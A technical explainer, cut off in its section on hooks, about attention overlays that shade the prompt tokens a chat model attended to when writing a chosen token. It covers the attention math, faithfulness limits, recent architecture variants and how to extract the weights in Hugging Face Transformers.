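# Highlighting the input tokens a chat model attended to when it wrote a selected token

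## What an attention overlay is

An attention overlay is a display that lets a reader click one token of a language model's answer and see the earlier tokens shaded. Darker shading means the model gave a token more attention when it produced the clicked one. A token is the unit of text that the model reads and writes, often a word or part of one. "Attention" is a technical term for a set of weights, between 0 and 1, that determine how much information flows from each earlier position in the text into the current one. The display is appealing because the shading looks like a record of where the answer came from.

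Suppose the prompt is "Ann has a red car. Ben has a blue car. What colour is Ben's car?" and the model answers "Blue". When a reader clicks "Blue", the overlay turns "blue" in the second sentence dark, gives "Ben" a lighter tint and leaves the first sentence almost white. Most people would take this to show the model looking up the answer, and they might be right. How well the shading supports that reading depends on what the model does before "Blue" appears.

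### From the prompt to "Blue"

Given a sequence of tokens, a chat model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The surrounding software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to the company's software library for running language models, all models of this type "continue a sequence of tokens", whether or not they have had chat training.

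Tokens do not always match whole words. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes how the tokenizer of Claude Haiku 3.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, splits "interpretability" into "interpret" and "ability", and the year 1776 into "1" and "776". An overlay that works token by token can therefore shade only part of a word. Capitalization usually changes the token too, so "Blue" in the answer is probably a different token from "blue" in the prompt, and the model has to do slightly more than copy what it found.

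The sequence also contains tokens that the reader never typed and may never see. For many models, it starts with a special token. Next there is often a system message, in which the service's operator tells the model how to behave. Markers then show where each speaker's turn begins or ends. These differ between models, even between Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, which share a base model. Many formats end the prompt with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, because without it the model may continue the user's message. So the last token before "Blue" is often such a marker rather than the question mark.

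An overlay can either show these tokens, which puzzles people, or hide them along with the attention they received. If the system message in the car example said "answer in one word", its tokens might receive a fair share of the attention behind "Blue", and a reader who sees only the visible chat couldn't tell that they had.

Nearly all current chat models are versions of the transformer, a design from 2017. The description here follows *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has 96). Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, and both add their output to the vector at each position. This running vector, which the paper calls the residual stream, is the sum of the original token's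 vector and everything the layers have added so far. After the final layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into probabilities for the next token.

The attention part of a layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head has its own set of weights over the earlier positions. It copies information from the residual stream at each of those positions, in proportion to the position's weight, and adds it to the residual stream at the current position. The feed-forward part works on each position separately.

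Elhage and colleagues illustrate this division of labour with a transformer that has no layers. Such a model can predict the next token only from the current one. In the car example, it would have to predict the answer from only the fact that the assistant's turn has begun. In a standard transformer, attention heads carry the information about Ben and his car to the last position, possibly by way of other positions. Attention is the only way one part of the text can affect the processing of another in such a model, which seems to me the best argument for looking at attention weights.

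Attention weights don't show what the feed-forward layers do with the information that attention moves, and those layers are hard to study. Elhage and colleagues mostly analysed toy transformers with at most two layers and no feed-forward layers, and reported much less success in understanding feed-forward layers than attention heads.

### From translation grids to shaded text

Pictures of attention weights are older than the transformer. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) describes a system that translated English into French. Earlier neural translators of this kind compressed the whole source sentence into a single fixed-length vector and tended to do badly on long sentences. The new system kept a vector for every English word and computed a new set of weights over the English words before writing each French word.

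Bahdanau and colleagues printed these weights as greyscale grids, with the English words along one axis and the French words along the other. Squares ranged from black for a weight of 0 to white for a weight of 1. Each row showed the weights for one generated word, so it was effectively an attention overlay.

The grids were persuasive. When the system translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", the row for "zone" was bright at "Area", and the next two rows were bright at "Economic" and "European", matching the reversed word order in French. When it translated "the man" as "l'homme", the row for "l'" put weight on both "the" and "man", which makes sense because the form of the French article depends on the noun after it. Bahdanau and colleagues concluded that the grids show which source positions "were considered more important when generating the target word".

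The word "important" causes much of the later trouble. The weights set how much of each position's vector goes into a sum, so a bright square doesn't establish whether that position mattered for the choice of the French word. A bright square at "Area" also wasn't strictly about that word, because the vector at each English position summarised the whole sentence, with most emphasis on the words nearby.

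As early as 2017, *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* compared attention weights with the word alignments that a conventional alignment program produced for the same sentences. It warned that attention may produce alignments that match neither the program's output nor a person's intuition.

Transformers produce many more sets of attention weights than the 2014 system, which had one per output word. Vig (2019) points out in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* that BERT-Large, a Google model from 2018, has 24 layers with 16 heads each, and so produces 384 separate attention patterns for a single input. Vig's open-source tool, BertViz, which builds on a 2017 visualiser by Llion Jones, draws attention as lines between two copies of the text, with thicker lines for larger weights and a colour for each head. The user chooses which heads of one layer to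 show. If the user then selects a token, the tool keeps only that token's lines and shades the tokens at the other end according to their weights. The chat overlay uses the same interaction.

Vig used it on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with two prompts that began with a doctor asking a nurse a question. In one head, "She" attended strongly to "nurse", while "He" attended more to "doctor". Vig wrote that this may mean the model encodes a gender bias when it works out whom a pronoun refers to.

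Within a few months, Vig changed his description of what such pictures are useful for. *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models*, the first description of the tool, from April 2019, says that attention can help interpret a model's decisions. The June paper keeps this general recommendation but adds that attention may be of limited value for explaining individual predictions, such as the one a reader asks about by clicking "Blue".

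Later tools display attention in several ways. The *Token Attention Visualizer*, a web demo, still draws lines, but lets the user hide those weaker than a chosen threshold. *A Sentence-Level Visualization of Attention in Large Language Models*, by Seo, Yoo and colleagues, combines token weights into links between whole sentences to keep long documents legible. Anthropic's HeadVis shows running text, and a researcher can hover over a token to see where a particular head attends from there.

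The closest example to a chat overlay is *attention*, a small open-source project that the GitHub user mattneary describes as made for users of language models. When a user selects a stretch of text in the demo, it shades the text by attention weight, averaged over all layers and heads. In a sentence credited to a 2020 paper by Abnar and Zuidema, mattneary warns that it is wrong to equate attention with explanation, but adds that attention can still offer plausible and meaningful interpretations.

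An attention overlay requires a model whose internal values can be inspected. In *Find By Idea*, a master's thesis at Hasselt University in Belgium, Martens (2025) could access the attention values of Meta's openly released Llama models but not those of OpenAI's newer GPT models. Martens is also unenthusiastic about showing these values to the public, saying they are rarely useful to a typical user and hard to interpret even for developers.

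### Three claims a reader may take from the shading

Part of the difficulty is that one dark patch on "blue" invites several conclusions at once.

The most modest claim is that the model read this position, meaning only that heads copied information from the position of "blue" on the way to predicting "Blue". Attention weights are direct evidence for this, since they are the proportions in which the heads copied. But the shade usually blends many heads, which may have done quite different things. Also, after a few layers, the vector at "blue" includes material that earlier heads added from the words before it, quite possibly including "Ben", so a head can read the position for something other than the word "blue".

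A stronger conclusion is that the token influenced the answer. This is a claim about what would have happened without the token, but the weights come from a single run that included it. The natural test is to run the model again with "blue" removed or masked, which is called ablation, and measure how far the probability of "Blue" falls. If it drops from 0.98 to 0.30 (invented figures), the token had a large influence in that setting. If it barely moves, the dark shade was misleading about the token's influence.

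A pale token can also influence the answer. If the question says "Ann's" instead of "Ben's", any competent model will answer "Red", so "Ben's" strongly affects the answer whatever its shade. It may be pale only because its information reached the last position through another token.

The two weaker claims can be true even when the strongest one, that the shading explains why the model answered as it did, is false. A reader who sees "Ben" and "blue" shaded will probably assume that the model found the person named in the question, found the sentence about that person, and reported the colour. But a model that just repeated the last colour mentioned would also answer "Blue". It would also read the position of "blue", and removing "blue" would change its answer.

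A different experiment can distinguish the two procedures. If Ben's sentence comes first and Ann's second, the crude model answers "Red" while the careful one still answers "Blue". Even this result rules out only one rival explanation. Positive evidence for the explanation would have to cover what the heads copied and what the later layers did with it.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful to the degree that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that this holds whether or not the explanation is faithful or the model's answer is correct. The overlay on Ben's car is very plausible because "Ben" and "blue" are the words a person would underline to justify the answer,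 but that reveals very little about how the model reached it.

Jacovi and Goldberg invent a heat map to show that an explanation can help people without reflecting how the model works. The map highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People who use it would get better at judging when to trust the model, because highlighted content words look sensible and highlighted commas don't. A user study could correctly report that the map helps, even though it has no connection with how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness altogether, since somebody who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model's workings would not have needed the explanation.

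They treat a heat map as a claim that some parts of the input mattered more than others, which testers can try to disprove, for instance by deleting the highlighted words and checking whether the output changes. They also note an assumption behind such maps, which they don't necessarily endorse, that each part of the input contributes independently of the rest. The car example violates this assumption. "Blue" is the right answer because of how "Ben's" in the question combines with "Ben" and "blue" in the second sentence, and shading each token separately can't show that combination.

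Faithfulness is a matter of degree. Any explanation simplifies, so a determined critic can always find an input on which it fails. Jacovi and Goldberg consider collecting such failures unproductive and prefer to ask whether a method is faithful enough to be useful for a given model and task, or even for a single input. An overlay could be faithful enough for short factual questions, like the one about Ben's car, but not for a long chain of reasoning.

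## How attention weights are computed

The number that determines a token's shading starts as a comparison between two vectors in a single attention head. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) describes the calculation, and chat models still use some version of it in at least some of their layers.

### One head, step by step

At each position $i$, a head takes the vector $x_i$ from the residual stream and multiplies it by three matrices that it learned in training:

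$$q_i = x_i W^Q, \qquad k_i = x_i W^K, \qquad v_i = x_i W^V$$

The results are the query, key and value vectors for that position. People often describe the query as what the position is looking for and the key as what it has to offer. This is a fair way to remember them, although nobody specifies what either vector should contain. The value vector is the information that the head copies. All three are usually much shorter than $x_i$. In the 2017 model, $x_i$ had 512 numbers, and each of a layer's eight heads used queries, keys and values of 64 numbers each.

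To look back from position $i$, the head takes the dot product of $q_i$ with the key at every position it may read. That means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products, so vectors that point in similar directions give a large result. The head then divides by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key, to get a scaled score. A function called the softmax turns the scaled scores into weights by raising $e$ to the power of each one and dividing by the total:

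$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight from query position $i$ to position $j$, $m$ runs over all the positions the head may read, and $o_i$ is the head's output. Vaswani and colleagues write the outputs for a whole text at once as softmax$(QK^\top/\sqrt{d_k})V$, where the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the query, key and value vectors.

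Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ has a large effect on the weights. If the entries of the query and key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, so keys with more dimensions tend to give dot products of larger magnitude. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that these large dot products push the softmax into a region where its gradients are tiny, which would make the head hard to train.

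The condition $m \le i$ in the formula is the causal mask, which lets a head attend only to position $i$ and earlier positions. In practice, the software sets the scaled scores of later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, so they get zero weight because $e^{-\infty}$ is 0.

Now suppose the prompt about Ann and Ben had only five tokens: a start token, "red", "Ben", "blue" and "?". The query position is "?", because the model predicts "Blue" from there. With invented scaled scores, the head's attention row comes out like this:

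| Token | Scaled score | $e$ to that power | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0.69 | 1.99 | 0.10 |
| "red" | 0 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| "Ben" | 1.10 | 3.00 | 0.15 |
| "blue" | 2.56 | 12.94 | 0.65 |
| "?" | 0 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

The third column adds up to 19.93, and dividing each entry by that total gives the fourth column. If each key has 64 entries, the raw dot product for "blue" was eight times its scaled score, or 20.48. Without the division by eight, the attention weight on "blue" would have been more than 0.9999.

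Next, the head mixes the value vectors. Suppose each had two entries: (0, 0) for the start token, (4, 0) for "red", (1, 1) for "Ben", (0, 4) for "blue" and (1, 0) for "?". Multiplying each vector by its weight and adding the results gives (0.40, 2.75). Most of the second entry comes from "blue", and half of the first comes from "red", although its weight is only 0.05.

Finally, the layer concatenates the outputs of its heads and multiplies the result by another learned matrix, the output projection $W^O$, to produce a vector the length of the residual stream. This is equivalent to multiplying each head's output by its own slice of $W^O$ and adding the results. Two heads that both give "blue" a weight of 0.65 can therefore add quite different vectors to the residual stream, and their attention rows would not show the difference.

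### Weights are relative to the rest of the row

Only the differences between scaled scores affect the weights. If every scaled score in the table were 10 lower, the weights would be the same. "Blue" gets about 13 times the weight of "red" because its scaled score is 2.56 higher, and $e^{2.56}$ is about 13. The softmax also makes the weights sum to 1, however well or badly the keys match the query, so a weight of 0.65 could mean that the key at "blue" matched very well, or that it matched badly and every other key matched worse.

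For the same reason, a token's weight can fall even when its own score stays the same. Adding a second "blue" before the question mark, also with a scaled score of 2.56, raises the total to 32.87. Each "blue" then gets a weight of 0.39, and the weight of "Ben" drops from 0.15 to 0.09.

The effect is much larger in long prompts. If a thousand filler tokens, each with a scaled score of 0, come before the question mark, the weight on the original "blue" falls to 0.013. The filler tokens together get 98% of the weight, even though "blue" still gets 13 times as much as any one of them. (In a real model the extra text would probably also change the vectors, and therefore the scaled scores, so this example shows only the effect of the softmax.) It is therefore reasonable to compare weights within one row, but mostly not to compare a weight from a short chat with one from a long chat.

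### A triangle for the prompt, then one row per token

Models process the prompt differently from the answer. Engineers call the two phases prefill and decode.

During prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens at once, and each head computes a row of attention weights for every position. The first row has one weight, 1.00, from the start token to itself. Each later row has one more weight, up to five in the row for "?". Together, the rows form a triangular matrix with 15 weights, because the causal mask removes the other 10 of the 25 possible pairs. A prompt of 1,000 tokens produces 500,500 weights per head, so software that stores them all soon runs short of memory.

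Because of the mask, no head can copy the colour of Ben's car back to the position of "Ben", however useful that would be.

Decode starts once the software has picked "Blue" and appended it. The model then runs only the new position. Each head computes one query, one key and one value vector for that position, compares the query with six keys, and produces one new row of six weights. The other five keys and their value vectors come from the prompt, and the model has already stored them in the key-value cache. It can reuse them because the causal mask prevents earlier positions from depending on later ones, so the old keys and values never change. No later step uses the old queries or weights, so the model doesn't need to store them.

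In this example, the row that led to "Blue" is the last row of the prefill triangle. The first row from decode led to the token after "Blue".

*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), a report from the team behind the Qwen models, notes that the computation for full attention grows with the square of the text's length and that the cache grows in proportion to the length. Attention over the whole context dominates prefill, while moving data in and out of memory dominates decode. Most recent changes to attention are meant to reduce this computation or data movement, and several of them affect which weights exist.

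*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes an extreme case, a 40-layer model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its upper 20 layers compute their long-range keys and values directly from the output of layer 20, so most prompt tokens can skip them. During prefill, the model runs only the last 128 prompt tokens through these layers. On a long prompt, the upper layers compute only the last 128 rows of the attention triangle. These include the row for the last prompt position, which produces the first token of the answer, but an overlay couldn't show what the upper layers attended to from positions in the middle of a long document.

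### Position and shared keys

The formula so far does not depend on word order. If two positions held identical vectors, their keys would match the query equally well, however far away they were. Vaswani and colleagues therefore added a position vector to each token's vector before the first layer. Many current models instead use rotary position encoding, which encodes position inside each head.

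Rotary encoding treats the entries of a query or key as pairs, and each pair as a point on a plane. It rotates every point about the origin by an angle proportional to the token's position. When the head takes the dot product, the two rotations partly cancel, and only their difference remains:

$$\text{scaled score}_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot R_{j-i}\, k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

$R_{j-i}$ is a rotation that depends only on the distance between the two positions, so identical keys at different distances can have different dot products with the same query. Suppose a head's queries and keys have only two entries each, the rotation is 30 degrees per position, and the query at "?" and the keys at "red" and "blue" are all (1, 0) before rotation. "Blue" is one place back, so its dot product is the cosine of 30 degrees, or 0.87. "Red" is three places back, so its dot product is the cosine of 90 degrees, or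 0.

Real heads have many pairs that rotate at different speeds, so moving a token further away doesn't necessarily lower its scaled score. A long system message at the start of the chat shifts "blue" and "?" equally, so the distance between them stays the same.

Standard rotary encoding rotates queries and keys but not values, so it changes how much a head copies from each token, but not what it copies. Many models rotate only part of each vector. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), for example, rotates 64 of a head's 512 dimensions. Because this model uses one vector as both key and value, the copied information would otherwise carry its absolute position, so the model has to rotate each head's output back afterwards.

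Opinions differ on whether explicit position encoding is necessary. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* reports little difference in pretraining between versions of the model with and without rotary encoding, but after later training the version without it was much more likely to keep generating text without stopping. The Qwen team therefore kept rotary encoding in the attention layers. The Chinese company Moonshot AI left it out of Kimi K3, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*.

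Grouped-query attention, another common change, matters less for an overlay than one might expect. In the 2017 design, each head has its own key and value vectors, and the cache holds them all. With grouped-query attention, several heads share one set. *DeepSeek-V4* describes eight sets as a common configuration. A layer with 64 query heads would then need an eighth of the cache. DeepSeek-V4 itself uses a single set for all query heads, of which there are 64 in the smaller model and 128 in the larger.

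Each head still has its own query, though, so each has its own attention row. One head's query might match the shared key at "Ben", while another's might match the shared key at "blue". A tool that reads attention weights from such a layer gets 64 rows per position, as it would without sharing.

### Where recent models depart from the standard row

The simplest variation lets a head attend only to the most recent tokens. *One Token, Many Lessons* (2026) defines this sliding-window attention by starting the sums in the attention formula at position $i - W + 1$ instead of at the beginning, where $W$ is the window size. Earlier tokens get no weight, and the remaining weights still add up to 1, so they are larger than they would be without the window. With a window of three tokens, "?" could attend only to "Ben", "blue" and itself, and the weight of "blue" would rise from 0.65 to 0.76 even though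 its scaled score stayed the same.

Models usually combine window layers with layers that can attend to more distant tokens. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that interleaves the two, and states that very small windows or too few global layers can badly hurt performance, especially on long texts. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses only a 128-token window in its first two layers. Its other layers combine a window of the same size with long-range attention. If Ben's sentence were 5,000 tokens back, a pure window layer would give it no weight when predicting "Blue". Information from the sentence could still reach that layer, but only if earlier layers had moved it to a position inside its window.

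MiMo-V2-Flash also changes the softmax, following OpenAI's gpt-oss. Each head learns one extra number, a sink term, and adds $e$ to the power of that number to the denominator. The sink has no position and no value vector. If it were 2.56 in the five-token example, "blue" would get 0.39, as it did when a second "blue" joined the prompt, but the other 0.39 would go to the sink instead of a token, so the visible row would sum to 0.61. DeepSeek-V4 has the same feature, and *DeepSeek-V4* notes that it allows a head's total attention to be close to 0. A tool that rescales every row to sum to 1 would hide how little attention such a head gave to the tokens.

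Sparse attention processes the whole text but computes attention weights for only some of its tokens. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a small extra component, the lightning indexer, which gives each earlier token an index score for the current query. The main attention heads then apply the softmax only to the tokens with the highest index scores. *IndexCache* (2026) gives the number of tokens kept as 2,048. In a text of 100,000 tokens, this leaves about 98% of each row empty. A prompt shorter than 2,048 tokens, like the one about Ben's car, keeps all its tokens.

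An empty place in a sparse row means the heads never compared their queries with that token's key, so there is no weight to recover, not even the tiny one the token might have in a full row. The indexer did score the token, and it is first trained to imitate the combined attention of all the heads in the layer. One could display its scores, but they are not attention weights, because the model uses them to choose tokens and not to set how much it copies from each.

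Indexing every earlier token also takes a lot of compute. *ADIndex* (2026) points out that this compute still grows with the square of the text's length during prefill, and in proportion to the length for each generated token. Newer models reduce it in ways that affect the rows. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next averages the index keys of neighbouring tokens and selects whole blocks, but then expands each block into its tokens, so the main heads still compute one weight per token. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reuses selections across layers. The layout in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* implies that 38 of the model's layers share eight selections, each used by four or six layers. A token left out of one selection is absent from the long-range attention of every layer in that group, so its absence from six layers shouldn't count as six separate pieces of evidence.

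A token-by-token display is harder to produce for DeepSeek-V4, because it merges neighbouring tokens outside the 128-token window before the main heads attend to them. Some layers have one entry for every 4 tokens and select 512 or 1,024 entries, depending on the size of the model. Others have one entry for every 128 tokens and attend to all the entries. A head gives each entry a single weight. If "Ben has a blue" had become one entry, an overlay could shade all four tokens the same or divide the weight between them by some rule, but the head wouldn't have computed either result. The proportions in which the model merges tokens don't give one way to divide the weight, because the model learns a separate mixture for each of the entry's 512 dimensions. Entries in the 4-token layers also overlap, so each draws on 8 tokens.

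Linear attention goes further and has no row to display. The Qwen team's version, Gated DeltaNet, replaces the growing cache with a matrix of fixed size, the state, which the head updates at every token:

$$S_t = \alpha_t\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)\,S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^\top, \qquad y_t = S_t^\top q_t$$

$S_t$ is the state after token $t$, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $y_t$ is the head's output. The numbers $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ lie between 0 and 1 and depend on the current token. At each step the head multiplies the old state by $\alpha_t$, retrieves the value stored under the new key, and writes in a fraction $\beta_t$ of the difference between that value and the new one. If a later sentence said that Ben had painted his car green, and its key resembled the earlier one, "green" would partly overwrite "blue" in the state. A softmax head would keep both in its cache and give each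 its own weight.

*TokenGate* (2026) accordingly states that these layers have no attention weights. That is right about what the model computes, although one can get something similar by expanding the recurrence. The output $y_t$ is a weighted sum of all the value vectors so far, and the coefficient of $v_j$ is

$$\beta_j\, q_t^\top A_t A_{t-1} \cdots A_{j+1} k_j, \qquad \text{where } A_m = \alpha_m (I - \beta_m k_m k_m^\top)$$

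A tool could calculate these coefficients, but they can be negative and don't have to sum to 1, so it would be misleading to average them with softmax weights and show the result as one shade.

Few large models rely on linear attention alone. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer, and *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports the same ratio with a related method, Kimi Delta Attention. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 69 layers of Kimi Delta Attention and 24 with softmax attention, so an overlay can use only about a quarter of the model's 93 layers. Its successor K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, keeps the 69 linear layers and, as Raschka describes, switches the other 24 to sparse attention. On a long prompt, most entries in the attention rows from those 24 layers are therefore empty.

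The mixture can improve accuracy as well as efficiency. In *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*, a test model with three linear layers in every four beat one with full attention throughout on eight of nine benchmarks, averaging 53.8% against 49.9%. The Qwen team keeps some softmax layers because a linear layer's fixed-size state has trouble reproducing exact details from earlier in the text, such as those needed to answer the question about Ben's car.

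*Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that in hybrid models, the softmax layers perform the lookup, but the linear layers help build the query that determines what they look up. An overlay that ignores the linear layers therefore leaves out part of the process. In the car example, a softmax head might give "blue" most of its weight because earlier linear layers had already encoded that the question was about Ben. The overlay would show a dark patch on "blue" but no weights for the earlier step that led to it.

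## Getting the weights for one output token

To shade the prompt for "Blue", a tool has to take one attention row from each head, the row at the position just before "Blue", because the model predicts "Blue" from that position. The row at "Blue" itself is one position too late, since the model uses it to predict the next token.

### The row before the token

In the five-token version of the prompt, the weights that helped produce "Blue" are in the row at "?", the position before it. The model computed the row at "Blue" only after the software had appended "Blue", and that row helped predict the next token, perhaps a full stop or the token that ends the turn.

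Here are both rows for one head. The left column repeats the earlier example, and the numbers on the right are also invented:

| Token | Row at "?" | Row at "Blue" |
|---|---|---|
| start | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| "red" | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| "Ben" | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| "blue" | 0.65 | 0.18 |
| "?" | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| "Blue" | none | 0.20 |

The left column shows what this head attended to while the model was working out the answer, which is what most readers want to know when they click "Blue". The right column shows what the head attended to after the answer was written. It can look just as convincing because some heads attend from a word to earlier copies of the same word, so the row at "Blue" may be dark at "blue" even if the model guessed.

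The model finished computing the row at "?" before the software picked a token. If random sampling had produced "Red" instead of "Blue", the row would have been identical, and an overlay would shade the prompt the same way. The row therefore can't show why the model gave one token a higher probability than the other.

Several existing tools show the row at the selected token itself. BertViz draws lines from the attending token to the tokens it attends to, as *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (2019) explains, so a user who wants the row the model used to write "Blue" has to select the token before it. HeadVis also shows where a head attends from the token under the cursor. In *iScore* (2024), a tool for studying how language models grade summaries, clicking a token shows the weights from that token.

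Those tools use the appropriate row for their purposes. The model in *iScore* grades a finished text, so there is no next token to explain. Vig's example of "She" attending to "nurse" concerns how the model interprets a pronoun it has already read. The design becomes a mistake when someone copies it into a chat window and labels the weights as the attention the model used to write the clicked word.

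### Reading the rows from an open-weight model

The simplest way to get attention weights from an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, is to use Hugging Face's Transformers library. Its `generate()` function returns them if the caller enables `output_attentions` and `return_dict_in_generate`. The model also has to run with the library's basic attention code, called "eager", because the faster versions generally don't return the weights.

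According to Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation*, the result contains one element for each generated token. Each element holds one array per layer, with the shape (batch size, heads, generated length, sequence length). "Generated length" is a confusing name, since it is really the number of query positions that the model processed in that step. With the usual key-value cache, the first step covers the whole prompt and every later step covers one new position. For a model with 32 heads per layer and the five-token prompt, the arrays look like this:

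| Step | Token it produced | Shape for each layer | Row to take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | "Blue" | (1, 32, 5, 5) | the last of five |
| 1 | the token after "Blue" | (1, 32, 1, 6) | the only one |

Taking the last row is correct at every step. It also deals with the one-position offset automatically, because the library stores each set of weights with the token that the step produced. In pseudocode:

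```
model = load("some open-weight model", attn_implementation="eager")
text = apply_chat_template(messages)
ids, spans = tokenize(text)        # spans[j]: characters of token j

out = model.generate(ids, output_attentions=True,
                     return_dict_in_generate=True)

def rows_for(t):                   # t = 0 is the first answer token
    return [layer[0, :, -1, :] for layer in out.attentions[t]]

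rows = rows_for(0)                 # the rows behind "Blue"
rows[l][h, j]                      # layer l, head h, weight on token j
```

One can also let the model finish its answer and then run the whole sequence through it again. In this forward pass, Hugging Face's library returns a square matrix of weights for every head, and the caller has to select row $p-1$ to get the weights used to write the token at position $p$. Because of the causal mask, these weights match the ones from generation apart from rounding. The second pass must use the original token IDs, because converting the answer to text and tokenizing it again can split some words differently, so that the rows describe a slightly different sequence.

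This second method also works for prompt tokens. The row before "blue" in the prompt shows which tokens the heads attended to while the model predicted what would follow "Ben has a". That prediction went unused because the next word was already in the prompt. The start token has no row before it, so clicking it can't produce an overlay.

The last step, mapping token positions to characters on the screen, has several complications. Many tokenizers can report which characters each token covers, but they count from the start of the formatted prompt, which includes markers and a system message that the reader doesn't see. The tool therefore has to record where each visible message begins. Many tokenizers also attach a space to the start of a word, so the highlight on "blue" would begin before the "b" unless the tool trims it. An emoji or a rare character may take several tokens and so have several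 weights. If the interface renders the answer's formatting, asterisks and other marks that received attention are hidden.

### Selecting several tokens

A reader may well want to select more than one token, for instance when a word consists of several. Each selected token has its own set of rows at the position before it, so a tool needs a rule for handling multiple sets.

Suppose Ben's car is dark blue and the model answers "Dark blue". In one head, the row behind "Dark" might give 0.60 to "dark" in the prompt and 0.10 to "blue". The row behind the answer's "blue" might give 0.10 to "dark" in the prompt, 0.50 to "blue" in the prompt, and 0.20 to the "Dark" already written in the answer. Averaging the two rows gives 0.35 for "dark" and 0.30 for "blue". These similar averages don't show that the head attended most to "dark" for the first word and most to "blue" for the second. Taking the larger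 weight for each token gives 0.60 and 0.50, which keeps the peaks, but the weights no longer sum to 1.

The 0.20 weight on the model's own "Dark" is awkward because that token is part of the selection. A tool meant to show only where the phrase came from might drop it. If the tool then rescales the rest of that row to sum to 1, the weight on the prompt's "blue" rises from 0.50 to 0.63, although the head copied no more from it than before.

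Averages also get less informative as the selection grows. If a reader selects "Ben's car is dark blue", the rows behind "is" count as much as the rows behind "blue". Summing has the same problem, and it also makes longer selections darker. For a short phrase, averaging by default and letting the reader step through the individual tokens is probably best.

### Why fast kernels have no weights to return

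The eager implementation is slow because it writes the full attention matrix to the GPU's main memory and reads it back. FlashAttention, a widely used alternative, avoids this. According to Hugging Face's *Attention backends*, all the library's attention implementations perform the same computation, but FlashAttention does it in small blocks, or tiles, that fit in the GPU's fast on-chip memory.

The five-token row shows why this leaves no weights behind. Suppose the kernel, the program that runs on the GPU, handles the start token and "red" in one tile and the other three tokens in the next. For each token, it raises $e$ to the power of the scaled score and adds the result to a running total. It also multiplies the result by the token's value vector and adds the product to a separate running sum.

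| | Running total | Running sum of value vectors |
|---|---|---|
| After start and "red" | 2.99 | (4.00, 0) |
| After "Ben", "blue" and "?" | 19.93 | (8.00, 54.76) |

Dividing the final sum by the final total gives (0.40, 2.75), the same output as in the ordinary calculation. But the kernel never computes the weight of 0.65 on "blue". That weight is 12.94 divided by 19.93, and the kernel discards the 12.94 before the total reaches 19.93. (Real kernels also subtract the largest score so far, to stop the exponentials from overflowing.)

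The memory saving is huge. Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 heads in all. For a text of 8,000 tokens:

| What to store, at 2 bytes per weight | Calculation | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Every full matrix | 8,000 × 8,000 × 1,024 × 2 | about 131 GB |
| One row per head | 8,000 × 1,024 × 2 | about 16 MB |

The eager code stores all 131 GB, even though nearly half of it is zeros from the causal mask. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre GPU, has 80 GB of memory.

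On a long prompt, the first step of the simple procedure returns every full attention matrix, even though the overlay needs only the last row of each. One way to avoid this is to process everything except the last prompt token with a fast kernel, which fills the cache, and then switch to the eager code for that last token and the answer. The library can make this switch without reloading the model. Each head then handles only one query at each step, and the first of these steps returns about 16 MB.

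If the reader can click any output token, the tool needs attention rows for all of them. For a 500-token answer to an 8,000-token prompt, these rows take up about 8.4 GB. The tool could store the rows from only one layer, which take up about 260 MB, or it could store nothing and compute a token's rows when the reader clicks it.

A system can also use the slow code only in the layers where it matters. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) describes a system that traces a model's reasoning about an image back to parts of the image. It uses standard attention in the layers that connect text to image and FlashAttention in the text-only layers. To save memory, it prioritizes caching layers 11 to 20, which contributed most to the attribution signal, and stores the weights as 16-bit numbers.

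### Hooks and recomputed rows

A hook is a function that runs whenever a chosen part of the model runs. It can copy that part's inputs and outputs without any change to the model's code. A hook can't copy the attention weights directly when the model uses FlashAttention, because the weights are neither an input nor an output.

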